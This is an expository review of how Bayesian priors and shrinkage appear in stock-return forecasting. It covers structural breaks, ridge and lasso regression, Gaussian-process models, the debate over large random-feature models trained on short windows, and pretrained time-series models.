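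Smith and Timmermann divided the stocks into 30 industries and tested whether returns, dividend growth and dividend yields break at the same time. They report a Bayes factor of 69 in favour of common breaks across these three series. Both models they compared assume that a break in any one series affects all 30 industries at once, so the test can't show whether different stocks break together.

Smith (2017), in *Noncommon Breaks*, tested the assumption using monthly stock returns and dividend yields for 17 countries from 1973 to 2017. In the model, each break has a window of several months, during which it can hit any country in any month or miss some countries entirely. The model also updates its probabilities based on which countries have already reacted, so if a break has hit 90% of the countries, the probability that it will hit the rest goes up.

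Smith found four breaks. Each affected the United States first, and the other countries typically followed one or two months later. These short delays matter little because the method takes three to eight months to detect a break.

Breaks that affect only some countries are a bigger problem. The break around the oil shock of the mid-1970s did not affect Hong Kong, Malaysia or Singapore. A model with common breaks reduced the slope on the dividend yield from about 4 to 0.5 in all 17 countries, although returns in those three remained as predictable as before. Investors there who relied on this model would have discarded a useful relationship because it had failed elsewhere. Smith's forecasts were more accurate than those of common-break models for most of the countries, and the published version (Smith, 2024) also reports significant gains over several alternatives.

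*Instability in Risk Premia* (Smith and Timmermann, 2020) relaxes the assumption that a break hits all stocks at once. It uses monthly data on US stocks, grouped by industry and by characteristics such as size and recent performance. The breaks of 1973 and 2008 hit almost every kind of stock, but others hit only certain industries or types of stock. Oil stocks moved first in 1973, telecommunications stocks in the crash after the technology boom, and financial stocks in 1929 and 2008. The delay between the first and last industries affected has become much shorter over time.

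These delays may be useful, because an investor who updates on the first industries to break can sell them before the slower ones react. In *Instability in Risk Premia*, the forecasts led investors to move out of oil stocks after 1973, telecommunications after 2001 and financial stocks after 2008. The gain in certainty equivalent was again about two points a year, though it came from a few episodes.

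Common timing is thus a reasonable approximation for the largest crises but a poor one for smaller breaks. The error it causes depends on whether the series share parameters. In Smith's simulations, a model with separate parameters for each series missed a break that affected only some of them, while a model with shared parameters detected the break but wrongly applied it to every series. The model in *Break Risk* gives each stock its own parameters, so it is more likely to miss a break confined to a few industries than to apply it to the whole market.

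## How machine-learning forecasts use priors, 2018 to 2026

Smith and Timmermann needed a sceptical prior because there are few returns in a new regime from which to estimate each slope. Machine-learning forecasters face a similar shortage of data because they use hundreds of predictors at once. Most of them respond by penalizing large coefficients, which often amounts to using a prior. But few published systems calculate a posterior, and even fewer use today's posterior as tomorrow's prior, so the claim that Bayesian updating is the core of machine-learning stock prediction is only partly true.

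Machine-learning papers do not always use the word "prior" in the Bayesian sense. *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial Priors* (Kim and Song, 2026) uses daily data to forecast stock returns over the next five days. Its "financial priors" are the recent returns of 13 well-known factors, which are fed into a neural network as inputs. They are not Bayesian priors because they do not describe a belief about an unknown quantity.

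### Why a penalty is a prior

Suppose a forecaster regresses returns on many predictors, with normal noise of variance σ². The prior for each coefficient βⱼ is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood and prior, so the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−Σ(rₜ − xₜ′β)² / 2σ² − Σβⱼ² / 2s²

The most probable coefficients make this as large as possible. Multiplying by −2σ² shows that they also minimize

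Σ(rₜ − xₜ′β)² + λ Σβⱼ², with λ = σ²/s²

This is ridge regression. The posterior is normal, so its most probable value is also its mean. For a single predictor with a mean of zero and a variance of one, ridge multiplies the least-squares slope by T/(T + λ), the same weight the data had in the update for an average return. If the market's volatility is 4.5% a month and the prior standard deviation of the slope is 0.2 percentage points, λ is about 506, and 50 years of monthly data get a weight of 54%.

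Ridge regression gives the same average forecast as a full Bayesian calculation if the assumptions about the prior and the noise are right. But it leaves out the uncertainty around that forecast, and ignoring that uncertainty can be costly, as it was for the investors in Johannes and colleagues' tests.

Lasso regression penalizes absolute values instead of squares. The corresponding prior is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|βⱼ|/b) and has a sharp peak at zero. The same steps give the penalty

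(2σ²/b) Σ|βⱼ|

For the single predictor above, lasso moves the least-squares slope towards zero by σ²/(bT), or sets it to exactly zero if it was already closer to zero than that. Forecasters like lasso because it discards predictors this way.

A Bayesian with the same prior would not discard the predictors that lasso drops. Suppose the least-squares slope is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, and the prior's scale, b, is also 0.1. Lasso gives a slope of zero, but the posterior mean is 0.05, half the least-squares estimate. The Laplace prior gives no probability to a slope of exactly zero, so lasso produces zeros only because it reports just the peak of the posterior.

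### What the usual penalty assumes

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) describes the standard form of ridge regression for forecasting stock returns, which penalizes the slopes but not the intercept. This amounts to a flat prior on the average return. With a very heavy penalty, the slopes shrink to nearly zero and the forecast is close to the average return in the training data. Merton showed that the average return is hard to estimate, but the penalty does not correct a training average that happened to be unusually high or low.

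The standard form also divides the sum of squared errors by T before adding a penalty of z Σβⱼ², so λ equals zT and the penalty grows with the sample. If z stays at one, ridge halves the slope on the single predictor whether it has ten years of data or a hundred. This does not match any fixed prior, which the data should eventually outweigh.

Forecasters usually choose the penalty again at each refit by testing several values on held-out data. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), which compares forecasts of the S&P 500, includes an alternative, Bayesian ridge regression. This method estimates the strength of the prior and the amount of noise together from the training data. Both approaches resemble Jorion's method, which also used the returns to determine how far to shrink the sample averages.

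A forecaster who treats the chosen penalty strength as known is overconfident. *Progression to the mean* (2026) makes this point about medical predictions and recommends including uncertainty about the penalty in the uncertainty about the coefficients. This probably matters more for stock returns, where even a useful forecast explains so little of the variation that a wide range of penalties fit almost equally well.

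### Neural networks and trees

Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (final version 2020) is the usual starting point for this research. It uses monthly data from March 1957 to December 2016. Its 920 predictors come from combining 94 characteristics of each stock with eight economic variables and adding industry indicators. The test covers 1987 to 2016, and the benchmark is a forecast of zero.

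| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all predictors | −3.46% |
| Elastic net (ridge and lasso penalties together) | 0.11% |
| Least squares, three predictors | 0.16% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

Penalties turned the large regression's very poor forecasts into slightly useful ones. A regression with only three predictors (a company's size, its ratio of book value to market value, and its recent performance) did slightly better. Using only these three is a very strong prior, because it sets every other slope to zero. The choice also benefits from hindsight, since researchers knew by 2018 that these three had predicted returns well.

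A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple nonlinear functions and has far more coefficients, called weights, than the regressions. Gu and colleagues restrained the weights with a lasso penalty and early stopping. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each improving the fit to the training data. Early stopping ends this process once the forecasts for a separate validation sample stop improving.

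In a linear regression it is possible to work out how closely early stopping resembles ridge. If the predictors are uncorrelated and every slope starts at zero, then after k steps of size a the slope on a predictor with variance d has reached a fraction

1 − (1 − ad)ᵏ

of its least-squares value. Ten steps of size 0.1 take the slope to 65% of that value for a predictor with a variance of 1, and to 10% for one with a variance of 0.1. Ridge with z equal to one gives 50% and 9%. Both methods learn quickly from predictors that vary a lot and slowly from the others. In a neural network the likeness is looser, because the weights start at random values and the effect of each one depends on the others. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting point, but few researchers would defend that starting point as a belief about the stock market.

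Gu and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starting weights and averaged their forecasts. Unlike Bayesian model averaging, this gives each network the same weight however well it explains the data. All ten were also trained on the same returns. If those returns include an unusual boom, the networks may agree closely and all be wrong, so the spread of their forecasts understates the uncertainty. Gu and colleagues did not use the procedure that would make such an average properly Bayesian in a linear model. That procedure starts each copy from its own draw from the prior, penalizes it for moving away from that draw, and trains it on returns with fresh random noise added.

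Boosted trees are further from Bayes' rule. A tree divides stocks into groups by their characteristics and forecasts the average return of each group. Boosting adds many small trees, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and scales down each tree's contribution, which has an effect similar to shrinkage. But the forecaster never states a probability distribution over possible trees, and the final forecast is neither the most probable value nor the average of any posterior. Bayesian versions of tree models exist, but they use a different method. Boosted trees predicted almost as well as the neural networks, so a forecast evidently does not need a Bayesian interpretation.

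### Refitting is not always updating

Refitting a model from scratch can be consistent with Bayes' rule. A ridge regression refitted every evening on all past data, with the same penalty λ, gives exactly the same coefficients as updating the posterior one return at a time. Most machine-learning systems depart from Bayesian updating because they leave the coefficients fixed for months, change the penalty after seeing the data, or drop old returns.

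Gu and colleagues refitted their networks every year, but new data entered the training set only after 12 years, because each fit reserved the latest 12 years for validation. The forecasts for 1987 came from networks trained on 1957 to 1974, and those for 2016 from networks trained on data up to 2003. Gu and colleagues therefore used data from the 2008 crash to help choose penalties and stopping points from 2009 onwards, but did not train any network in the test on it.

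Forecasts can change every day even if the parameters do not. Jon McAuliffe, co-founder of the hedge fund Voleon, said in 2023 on the Bloomberg podcast Masters in Business that the fund's software predicts price changes every trading day. In his simplified account of how to develop a prediction rule, researchers set aside a random half of the historical data, fit rules of every level of complexity to the other half, and then freeze those rules. They then choose the rule that most accurately forecasts the half they set aside.

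McAuliffe contrasted this approach with building a model from a theory of how prices form, and said predictive accuracy was the only measure of success. He didn't mention priors or how often Voleon refits its rules, so the interview gives no reason to call the firm's method Bayesian. Splitting the data at random puts days from the same crises in both halves. A random split protects well against mistaking noise for a pattern, but much less against changes in the market after the data end.

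### A prior against near-riskless profits

Penalties usually treat every coefficient alike, regardless of economic theory. In *Shrinking the Cross Section* (2018, journal version 2020), Kozak, Nagel and Santosh instead started from an economic argument about which average returns are plausible. They wanted to combine dozens of factors into the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. The portfolio's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the factors' average returns and Σ is the covariance matrix of their returns. When there are many factors, errors in estimating μ make these weights very unreliable.

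The argument uses principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the factors. The first captures as much of the factors' common variation as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. The last components hardly vary, so one that earned a high average return would offer a nearly riskless profit. Some investors would notice and trade until most of the profit was gone. Kozak and colleagues argue that this holds even if many other investors have mistaken beliefs, as long as those investors can't take unlimited positions.

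They therefore used a normal prior with a mean of zero for each component's average return, and made its standard deviation proportional to the component's variance d. The likely size of the Sharpe ratio then grows with the square root of d. A component with a hundredth of the variance of another has a likely Sharpe ratio only a tenth as large. After T periods, the sample average of a component has a noise variance of d/T. Weighing this against the prior variance gives the fraction of the sample average that the investor should believe:

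d / (d + γ)

γ is smaller when the sample is longer or the investor expects higher Sharpe ratios. With a γ of 4, the investor's estimate of a component's expected return is 96% of its average return in the sample if its variance is 100, 50% if the variance is 4, and only 6% if it is 0.25.

The formula looks like ridge regression, but a ridge penalty can imply different priors depending on how a researcher sets up the problem. Kozak and colleagues show that penalizing the squared portfolio weights in a regression of average returns on covariances shrinks minor components even more than their own prior does. Penalizing squared average returns instead shrinks all components equally, which would mean that minor sources of variation are as likely to have high Sharpe ratios as major ones. A researcher who adds a ridge penalty may adopt an economic assumption without noticing.

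Kozak and colleagues had no economic basis for setting γ, the strength of the shrinkage, so they chose it by cross-validation. They used daily returns from November 1973 to December 2017 on portfolios built from 50 anomalies, which are known patterns in stock returns. They divided the data into three blocks, estimated the weights on two, and measured how well these weights explained average returns in the third. The out-of-sample R² was far below zero without shrinkage and clearly positive with the best γ. Keeping only a few of the 50 portfolios made the results much worse, but four principal components did quite well and ten came close to the best result. As Kozak and colleagues point out, these scores are somewhat too high because they used the same data to choose γ.

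To test the portfolio, they estimated its weights on data up to the end of 2004 and tracked its returns from 2005 to 2017. It earned a large and highly significant return beyond what a standard five-factor model could explain. Few of the studies that discovered the anomalies used data from those years, so the result is hard to dismiss as data mining. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from this prior, because the portfolio also used many more factors than the model.

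The results for single anomalies are much less encouraging. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) applies a simple version of the shrinkage formula to about 200 of them, using monthly average returns after 2005. The t-statistic of each anomaly is its average return divided by the standard error. If every true average were zero, luck alone would give these t-statistics a variance of about one. The fraction of each measured return to believe is

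1 − 1 / (variance of the t-statistics)

The actual variance was 1.09, so the fraction is only 8%. An investor who had seen only the returns since 2005 would have had little reason to prefer one anomaly to another. Here too, the result depends on the target. The best anomaly's return falls to about 0.06% a month if the investor shrinks it towards zero, but to 0.13% if the investor shrinks it towards the average of all the anomalies.

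Both studies can be right, because many weak factors may form a good portfolio when their returns are not closely related. Kozak and colleagues also used three decades of earlier returns to choose the weights in their test.

Kozak and colleagues focused on uncertainty about average returns and treated the covariances as known. Feng and He (2019), in *Factor Investing*, estimated a joint posterior for the two, using monthly US data from 1978 to 2018. They gave each portfolio its own coefficients but drew them from a shared prior, whose settings they also estimated. Pettenuzzo and Timmermann had earlier used a shared prior to link successive regimes.

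Feng and He's forecasts beat those from lasso and random forests. Their forecast intervals contained the actual returns about as often as they should, and came closer to that rate than the alternatives' intervals did. A portfolio of industry sectors based on the forecasts earned 0.92% a month over the last 20 years of the data, including 0.32 percentage points that exposure to the market did not explain. The model predicted the average return slightly less accurately than a simple moving average of past returns did, so its advantage came more from measuring uncertainty than from better average forecasts.

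### A prior over functions

The models so far put a prior on a list of coefficients. A Gaussian process puts one directly on the function f that turns a stock's characteristics x into an expected return. Under this prior, the values of f for any set of stocks have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp[−½ Σ(xₚ − x′ₚ)² / ℓₚ²]

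The covariance is high for two stocks with similar characteristics and falls as they become more different. The length-scale ℓₚ determines how quickly it falls for each characteristic. This prior allows curves and interactions that a linear regression would miss, but makes abrupt jumps unlikely.

Given past returns r with independent noise of variance σ², the posterior mean for a new stock is

k*′(K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

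where K holds the covariances among the past observations, k* their covariances with the new stock, and I is the identity matrix. Kernel ridge regression, a standard machine-learning method, looks for the function that minimizes the squared errors plus λ times a measure of the function's complexity. Its solution is the same formula with λ in place of σ². The Gaussian process adds a posterior variance, which is larger for a stock unlike any in the data.

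Suppose s is 1 percentage point a month and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. If one stock earns 10% in a month, the forecast for an identical stock rises by 0.10 points. The forecast rises by 0.06 points for a stock one length-scale away in one characteristic, and by only 0.001 points for a stock three length-scales away. With 1,000 observations of identical stocks and independent noise, the data would get a weight of 91%. Returns in the same month share much of their noise, so a realistic model has to allow for common factors.

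### PanelGP

In *PanelGP*, Ruglioni and Filipovic (2026) used Gaussian processes to forecast the monthly returns of stocks in the S&P 500. In their model, a stock's expected return is the sum of its sensitivities to five factors, each multiplied by the factor's expected return. One set of functions turns 137 characteristics into the sensitivities, and another turns six economic variables, such as recent market volatility and inflation, into the expected factor returns. All the functions have Gaussian-process priors. The model also forecasts how the stocks will move together.

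Multiplying two uncertain quantities produces a posterior that is not normal and has no exact formula. Ruglioni and Filipovic approximated it with the closest normal distribution, by a standard measure, and described each sensitivity function through 160 reference points instead of every observation. They estimated the length-scales and other kernel settings as single values. The model thus has an explicit prior, partly learned from the data, and an approximate posterior.

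The test covers January 1995 to December 2024, with 465 to 497 stocks a month. The fixed versions were trained on data from 1960 to 1989 and then kept the same parameters. The yearly versions were retrained each year on the latest 30 years of data. The benchmark, instrumented principal component analysis (IPCA), has linear sensitivities and no priors. The table uses the version of IPCA with an intercept, which led to better portfolios than the version without one.

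| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Correlation of predicted and actual rankings | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Volatility of minimum-risk portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanelGP, fixed | 0.75% | 4.5% | 1.55 | 14.3% |
| PanelGP, yearly refit | 0.20% | 4.8% | 1.90 | 12.3% |
| IPCA, fixed | 0.29% | 3.1% | 1.17 | 16.3% |
| IPCA, yearly refit | 0.59% | 3.7% | 1.74 | 13.2% |

The Sharpe ratios are before trading costs, for a portfolio that uses both the return forecasts and the covariances. With costs of 0.1% of the value traded, the yearly versions had ratios of 1.52 and 1.35. These figures leave out the cost of borrowing shares to sell short and the effect of large trades on prices.

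Refitting PanelGP every year improved the portfolios but lowered the R² measured against a forecast of zero. Almost all of the fixed model's R² came from forecasting the average return of all stocks, which contributed 0.744 percentage points, while telling stocks apart contributed only 0.009. With yearly refitting, forecasting the average contributed 0.039 and telling stocks apart 0.164. This R² is therefore a poor measure of how well the fixed model chose stocks. Of the changes from refitting, only the fall in the volatility of the minimum-risk portfolio was statistically significant. PanelGP also had significantly lower volatility than the yearly IPCA, but the difference in their Sharpe ratios could easily be due to chance.

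The priors themselves seem to have helped. A version of PanelGP with linear sensitivities and constant expected factor returns has nearly the same structure as IPCA without an intercept, but it shrinks its estimates and accounts for their uncertainty. With fixed parameters, this version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.29 and an R² of 0.54%, compared with 0.84 and 0.31% for IPCA. The two methods differ in a few other ways, so the priors may not explain the whole gap.

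Even this model does not update in the strict sense, because each yearly fit starts afresh instead of using the previous posterior as its prior. Consecutive fits nevertheless share 29 of their 30 years of data. The very large models that other researchers fit to short windows of returns also start afresh with each fit.

Refitting also did not prevent performance from declining. The Sharpe ratio of the yearly PanelGP fell from 2.62 in 1995–2009 to 1.16 in 2010–2024, and every other model in the comparison declined too.

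PanelGP correctly identified which months and stocks tended to be riskier, but predicted too little variance for the riskiest ones. An investor who relied on those predictions would have held too much of the most volatile stocks. In simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, the predicted variances were almost exactly right. The model gives all stocks in a given month the same minimum variance, but real stocks differ in how much their returns vary because of stock-specific factors. Ruglioni and Filipovic suggest letting the minimum depend on each stock's characteristics, and add that the approximate posterior may also contribute to the underestimates.

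## Forecasts from short windows and pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

PanelGP used 30 years of data for each fit, and if the market has changed in that time, the oldest returns may be misleading. A short training window drops them but leaves very little data. With a volatility of 5% a month, the average of 12 monthly returns has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the average monthly excess return.

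With so few returns, most of the forecast has to come from a prior, whether or not the forecaster states it.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 predictors

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, combined a very short window with a very large model. They forecast monthly excess returns on the US stock market from 15 predictors. Fourteen came from Goyal and Welch's data, and the last was the previous month's return. Kelly and colleagues then turned these 15 numbers into as many as 12,000 new ones, which they called random features. Each feature is the cosine or sine of a random weighted sum of the predictors:

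cos(2ω′x) and sin(2ω′x)

Here x is the vector of predictors and ω is a vector of 15 weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. A regression on thousands of such features can fit almost any smooth curve.

With 12 months of data, this regression has a thousand times as many coefficients as observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 returns exactly. A ridge penalty close to zero picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Since the penalty λ equals σ²/s², a Bayesian would make this forecast only if they believed that the noise in monthly returns is negligible next to their predictable part, which hardly any investor believes.

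The strategy nevertheless did well on past data. Each month the investor held a position in the market proportional to the forecast. The yearly information ratio was about 0.30. This ratio is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain, divided by the volatility of that return. Performance improved with more features and was better with 12 months of data than with longer windows. Kelly and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. In an earlier version, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou credited the gains largely to the model's ability to predict recessions.

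This result was surprising because most of the predictors move slowly. The dividend yield may barely change in 12 months, and researchers had struggled to estimate its slope from decades of data.

### How the model weights the last 12 returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explained the result by rewriting the forecast. When a regression has more coefficients than observations and almost no penalty, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

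forecast = k′K⁻¹r

The vector r holds the 12 returns. The vector k measures how similar today's predictors are to those just before each of these returns, and K measures how similar the past months are to one another. (This is the Gaussian-process formula with a noise variance of zero.) With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is very close to

exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their predictors. Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, which changes the formula slightly. Nagel found that a small adjustment accounts for this, and that the adjusted formula reproduces the weights on the most recent return with a correlation of 0.99.

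Suppose today's predictors are at a distance of 0.5 from last month's and 1 from those of four months ago. The similarities are then 0.61 and 0.14, so last month's return counts for much more than the older one. If the predictors had moved twice as far, the similarities would drop to 0.14 and 0.0003. K⁻¹ adjusts these numbers for months that resemble each other, but last month's return still counts for more.

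Slow-moving predictors are nearly always closest to their most recent values. The model therefore gives the most weight to the latest returns and takes positions that profit if they continue, a strategy investors call momentum. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less similar to the present, so the model takes smaller positions. This is also why it tended to reduce its exposure before recessions without having learned anything about them.

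Nagel built a much simpler rule with the same two properties. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors over the year. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the large model with 12,000 features. Nagel's figure for the large model is lower than 0.30 because he did not rescale returns by their recent volatility, as rescaling can create a little false predictability. After Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, about two thirds of the large model's extra return disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Both strategies had made almost all of their gains by the 1970s.

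### Did the model learn from the returns?

A model might behave like a momentum strategy because it has learned that pattern from the data. To test this, Nagel created artificial returns that tend to reverse, by adding random shocks that partly undo themselves over the next two months. A model that learned from these returns should have put little or no weight on momentum.

In another test, he kept the returns unchanged but randomly flipped the sign of each month's surprise in each predictor. This removes most of the information about the direction of returns but keeps the predictors' persistence and their changes in volatility.

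| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Artificial returns that reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The large model kept trading on momentum when returns reversed, and lost money. This loss is not quite significant on its own, with a t-statistic of −1.8, and the added shocks made the artificial returns more than twice as volatile as the real ones. The third row is stronger evidence, because the strategy did almost as well after sign flips removed most of the information in its predictors. However, flipping signs preserves the predictors' volatility, which might itself help to forecast returns.

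The weights on past returns in any ordinary regression depend only on the predictors, so this alone is no objection to the method. With several decades of data, the same formula would average the returns that followed earlier months with a similar dividend yield. Over twelve consecutive months the predictors hardly vary, so there is little to distinguish the months except how recent they are. Daily data would not help much, because the predictors stay nearly the same from one day to the next.

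Nagel also calculated what the regression could earn if returns did depend on 12,000 features. Twelve observations cover only 12 directions in a space of 12,000, so on average they capture 0.1% of the sum of squared coefficients. Even if returns contained no noise, the yearly Sharpe ratio would be only about 0.10. With a realistic amount of noise, it would be about 0.02, far below what Kelly and colleagues found. Even under their own theory, there is reason to doubt that the model's profits came from what it learned from 12 months of data.

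### The reply from Kelly and Malamud

Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged the finding. One objection, which Nagel attributes to Daniel Buncic, is about how Kelly and colleagues handled the random weights. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of weights and averaged the resulting performance measures. If an investor instead averages the forecasts and then measures performance, it no longer improves with the number of features.

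Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. Their reply first appeared in July, before Nagel's paper, and they revised it in November. They have a good argument about averaging forecasts. Averaging 1,000 models with 12 features each produces a model with 12,000 features, so the average's good performance is hardly evidence for simplicity. They call this the virtue of ensemble complexity.

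Kelly and Malamud also distinguish a model's nominal complexity, which is its number of parameters, from its effective complexity. A regression with 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations can be much less flexible than it looks, because choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data restrains it even without an explicit penalty. They discuss how this helps large models in small samples and what the limits to learning are.

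They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors as persistent as the real ones. The strategy did not work with these predictors, which suggests that persistence alone cannot explain its profits. But the artificial predictors had constant volatility, and Nagel's explanation requires changing volatility. His sign-flipping test preserves the changes in volatility, and the strategy was still profitable.

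Nagel accepts the theory that a large model with suitable shrinkage often beats a small one that leaves out useful predictors. He also cites a study by Didisheim and colleagues that used random features of individual companies to build portfolios. The portfolios' Sharpe ratios were substantially higher with 360 months of data than with 12, as expected if the model was learning from the data. But for timing the whole market with 12 months of returns, Nagel's simple rule explains most of the performance without any such learning.

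### How much shrinkage a weak signal needs

A forecaster with little data can avoid some of these problems by using a stronger penalty. Take a single predictor with a variance of one and a true slope β. Ridge multiplies the least-squares slope by w = T/(T + λ). Its expected squared error, apart from the noise in the return itself, is

(1 − w)²β² + w²σ²/T

A forecast of zero has an error of β². Ridge is therefore better only if

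w < 2S / (1 + S), where S = Tβ²/σ²

If the predictor explains 1% of the variance in monthly returns, 12 months of data give an S of 0.12. To beat a forecast of zero, the forecaster then has to shrink the estimated slope to less than 21% of its original size, which requires a λ above 44. With 50 years of data, S is 6, and even the unshrunk slope gives a better forecast than zero.

These limits assume that the slope stays the same. If it halves just after the training window, the limit on w also halves. With 12 months of data, the forecaster then needs a λ above 100.

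Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derived a similar boundary for ridge regression on random features. The boundary depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the predictable part of returns with the noise. A weaker signal requires a larger penalty, and so more shrinkage, for the model to beat a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat that forecast however strong the signal is. If the true relationship is spread evenly over all directions of the feature space, no penalty is large enough for the model to beat it.

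Laguerre also found that the signal has to be stronger if the relationship changes after the training period. If the signal weakens, adding features increases the damage. This qualifies the case for large models, since forecasters usually choose a short window because the market is changing.

Investors can use the result to choose a prior that allows for some decline in predictability. Laguerre estimated the minimum penalty for forecasts of the US market, and the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. That comparison does not show that they would also beat Nagel's momentum rule.

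### Pockets of predictability

Another approach is to trade on recent relationships only when they seem to be working. In *Pockets of Predictability* (2023), Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann claimed that US stock returns are unpredictable most of the time but become predictable for short periods, which they called pockets. They used daily data from 1926 to 2016 and four predictors: the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the recent variance of returns.

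Their method has two steps. A regression on roughly the last two and a half years, with more weight on recent days, forecasts the next day's return. The forecaster then compares its past errors with those of the historical average:

difference = (return − historical average)² − (return − forecast)²

A positive difference means the regression did better that day. The second step smooths these differences over about a year to predict the next one. If the prediction is positive, the market is in a pocket and the investor uses the regression's forecast.

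Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in *Pockets of Predictability*, tried to replicate the results and found an error in the code. The second step used a window that extended into the future as well as the past, so it identified pockets partly from forecast errors that an investor at the time could not have known. When the researchers corrected the error, most of the original conclusions no longer held.

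Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) admitted the mistake in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*. They had compiled an old version of a function under a name that suggested it used only past data. The return forecasts were unaffected, so they argued that pockets might still exist even if investors could not have recognized them in time. But with the corrected code, the method found many very short pockets, some lasting only a day, and its forecasts inside them were large and erratic.

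They repaired the method with a Bayesian prior. Over a recent window, usually a year, they regressed actual returns on the forecasts. A coefficient of one would mean that investors should take the forecasts at face value, and zero that they should ignore them. Farmer and colleagues shrank this coefficient towards zero:

new coefficient = estimated coefficient / (1 + g)

They set g to 2, so the data get a weight of one third. If the estimated coefficient is 0.6, it shrinks to 0.2, and a next-day forecast of 0.10% is multiplied by 0.2 to give 0.02%. With a one-year window, this prior carries as much weight as two years of data in which the forecasts were worthless.

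With this change and a few others, the strategy again looked profitable. Its alpha, the return not explained by market exposure, ranged from 2.7% to 5.5% a year for the four predictors. Between 27% and 32% of the days fell inside pockets. But many pockets still looked like the result of chance. For the dividend yield, only 11 of 54 passed a test against simulated returns.

### The choice of prior and the cost of trading

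Farmer and colleagues got similar results with a g of 1 or 3. The shrinkage target mattered much more. In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) examined a strategy that averages the forecasts from all four predictors. Its alpha was 4.5% when they shrank the forecasts towards zero but only 1.1% when they shrank them towards the historical average. Both targets are reasonable priors, and Farmer and colleagues had used the historical average in an earlier version of their repair. Like any other setting, a prior chosen after seeing the returns can fit the noise in them.

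Other details had large effects too. The original method allowed for a time trend when predicting the error differences, and Farmer and colleagues dropped it as unimportant. Restoring the trend reduced the alpha from 4.5% to 1.7%. Leaving extreme forecasts uncapped removed more than a third of the alpha.

Cakici and colleagues combined nine such choices into 19,440 versions of the method. The published version did better than the vast majority of them, and most did not forecast significantly better than the historical average. The versions are not all equally sensible, so these counts are not probabilities. But an investor in 1926 could not have known which settings would work. After 1989, the typical version's alpha was close to zero, although the published version still did well before costs.

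The table gives yearly alphas for the published version at different trading costs, as a percentage of the amount traded.

| Cost | Treasury bill rate, full period | Treasury bill rate, 1990–2016 | Average of four forecasts, full period | Average of four forecasts, 1990–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48% | 5.63% | 4.51% | 4.85% |
| 0.05% | 4.56% | 3.45% | 2.11% | 1.84% |
| 0.10% | 3.64% | 1.27% | −0.29% | −1.16% |
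| 0.20% | 1.80% | −3.09% | −5.09% | −7.16% |

For the averaged forecast over the full period, each extra 0.05% of trading cost lowers the annual return by 2.4 percentage points, which implies that the investor trades about 48 times the value of the portfolio each year. Cakici and colleagues estimate that trading index funds or futures costs less than 0.05%, while trading the shares themselves can cost more than 0.30%. Costs therefore need not make the strategy unprofitable, but at 0.05% none of the alphas for 1990 to 2016 was statistically significant.

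### How a pretrained model carries a prior

A forecaster with too few recent returns can also learn from other data. Time-series foundation models are large neural networks trained on huge collections of series from many fields. An investor can use one to predict a stock's next return from its recent ones, without further training.

Chronos, from Amazon, treats numbers somewhat like words. It divides each series by its average absolute value and sorts the results into numbered bins. The network then gives the probability that the next value will fall into each bin, so its output is a predictive distribution. Google's TimesFM, trained to minimize squared error, instead reads blocks of consecutive values and produces a single forecast.

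Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, write the effect of this training as a prior for the network's parameters θ:

prior after training ∝ π₀(θ) × exp(−n × average loss)

Here π₀ is the belief before training and n is the number of training examples. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. The posterior from the training series becomes the prior for stock returns. In practice the developers keep only one setting of θ, so they lose the uncertainty about it.

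New prices do not change θ either, but the model's forecasts can still resemble Bayesian updating. Suppose the training collection contains several kinds of series. The forecast distribution with the smallest expected loss is then

P(next value | past) = Σ P(next value | past, kind k) × P(kind k | past)

The last term is a posterior. Its prior is the share of each kind of series in the training collection, and the values the model has just seen update that prior. A perfectly trained network would therefore apply Bayes' rule within each forecast, and real networks approximate this. Part of the prior is explicit in Chronos, because its training data include artificial series drawn from Gaussian processes.

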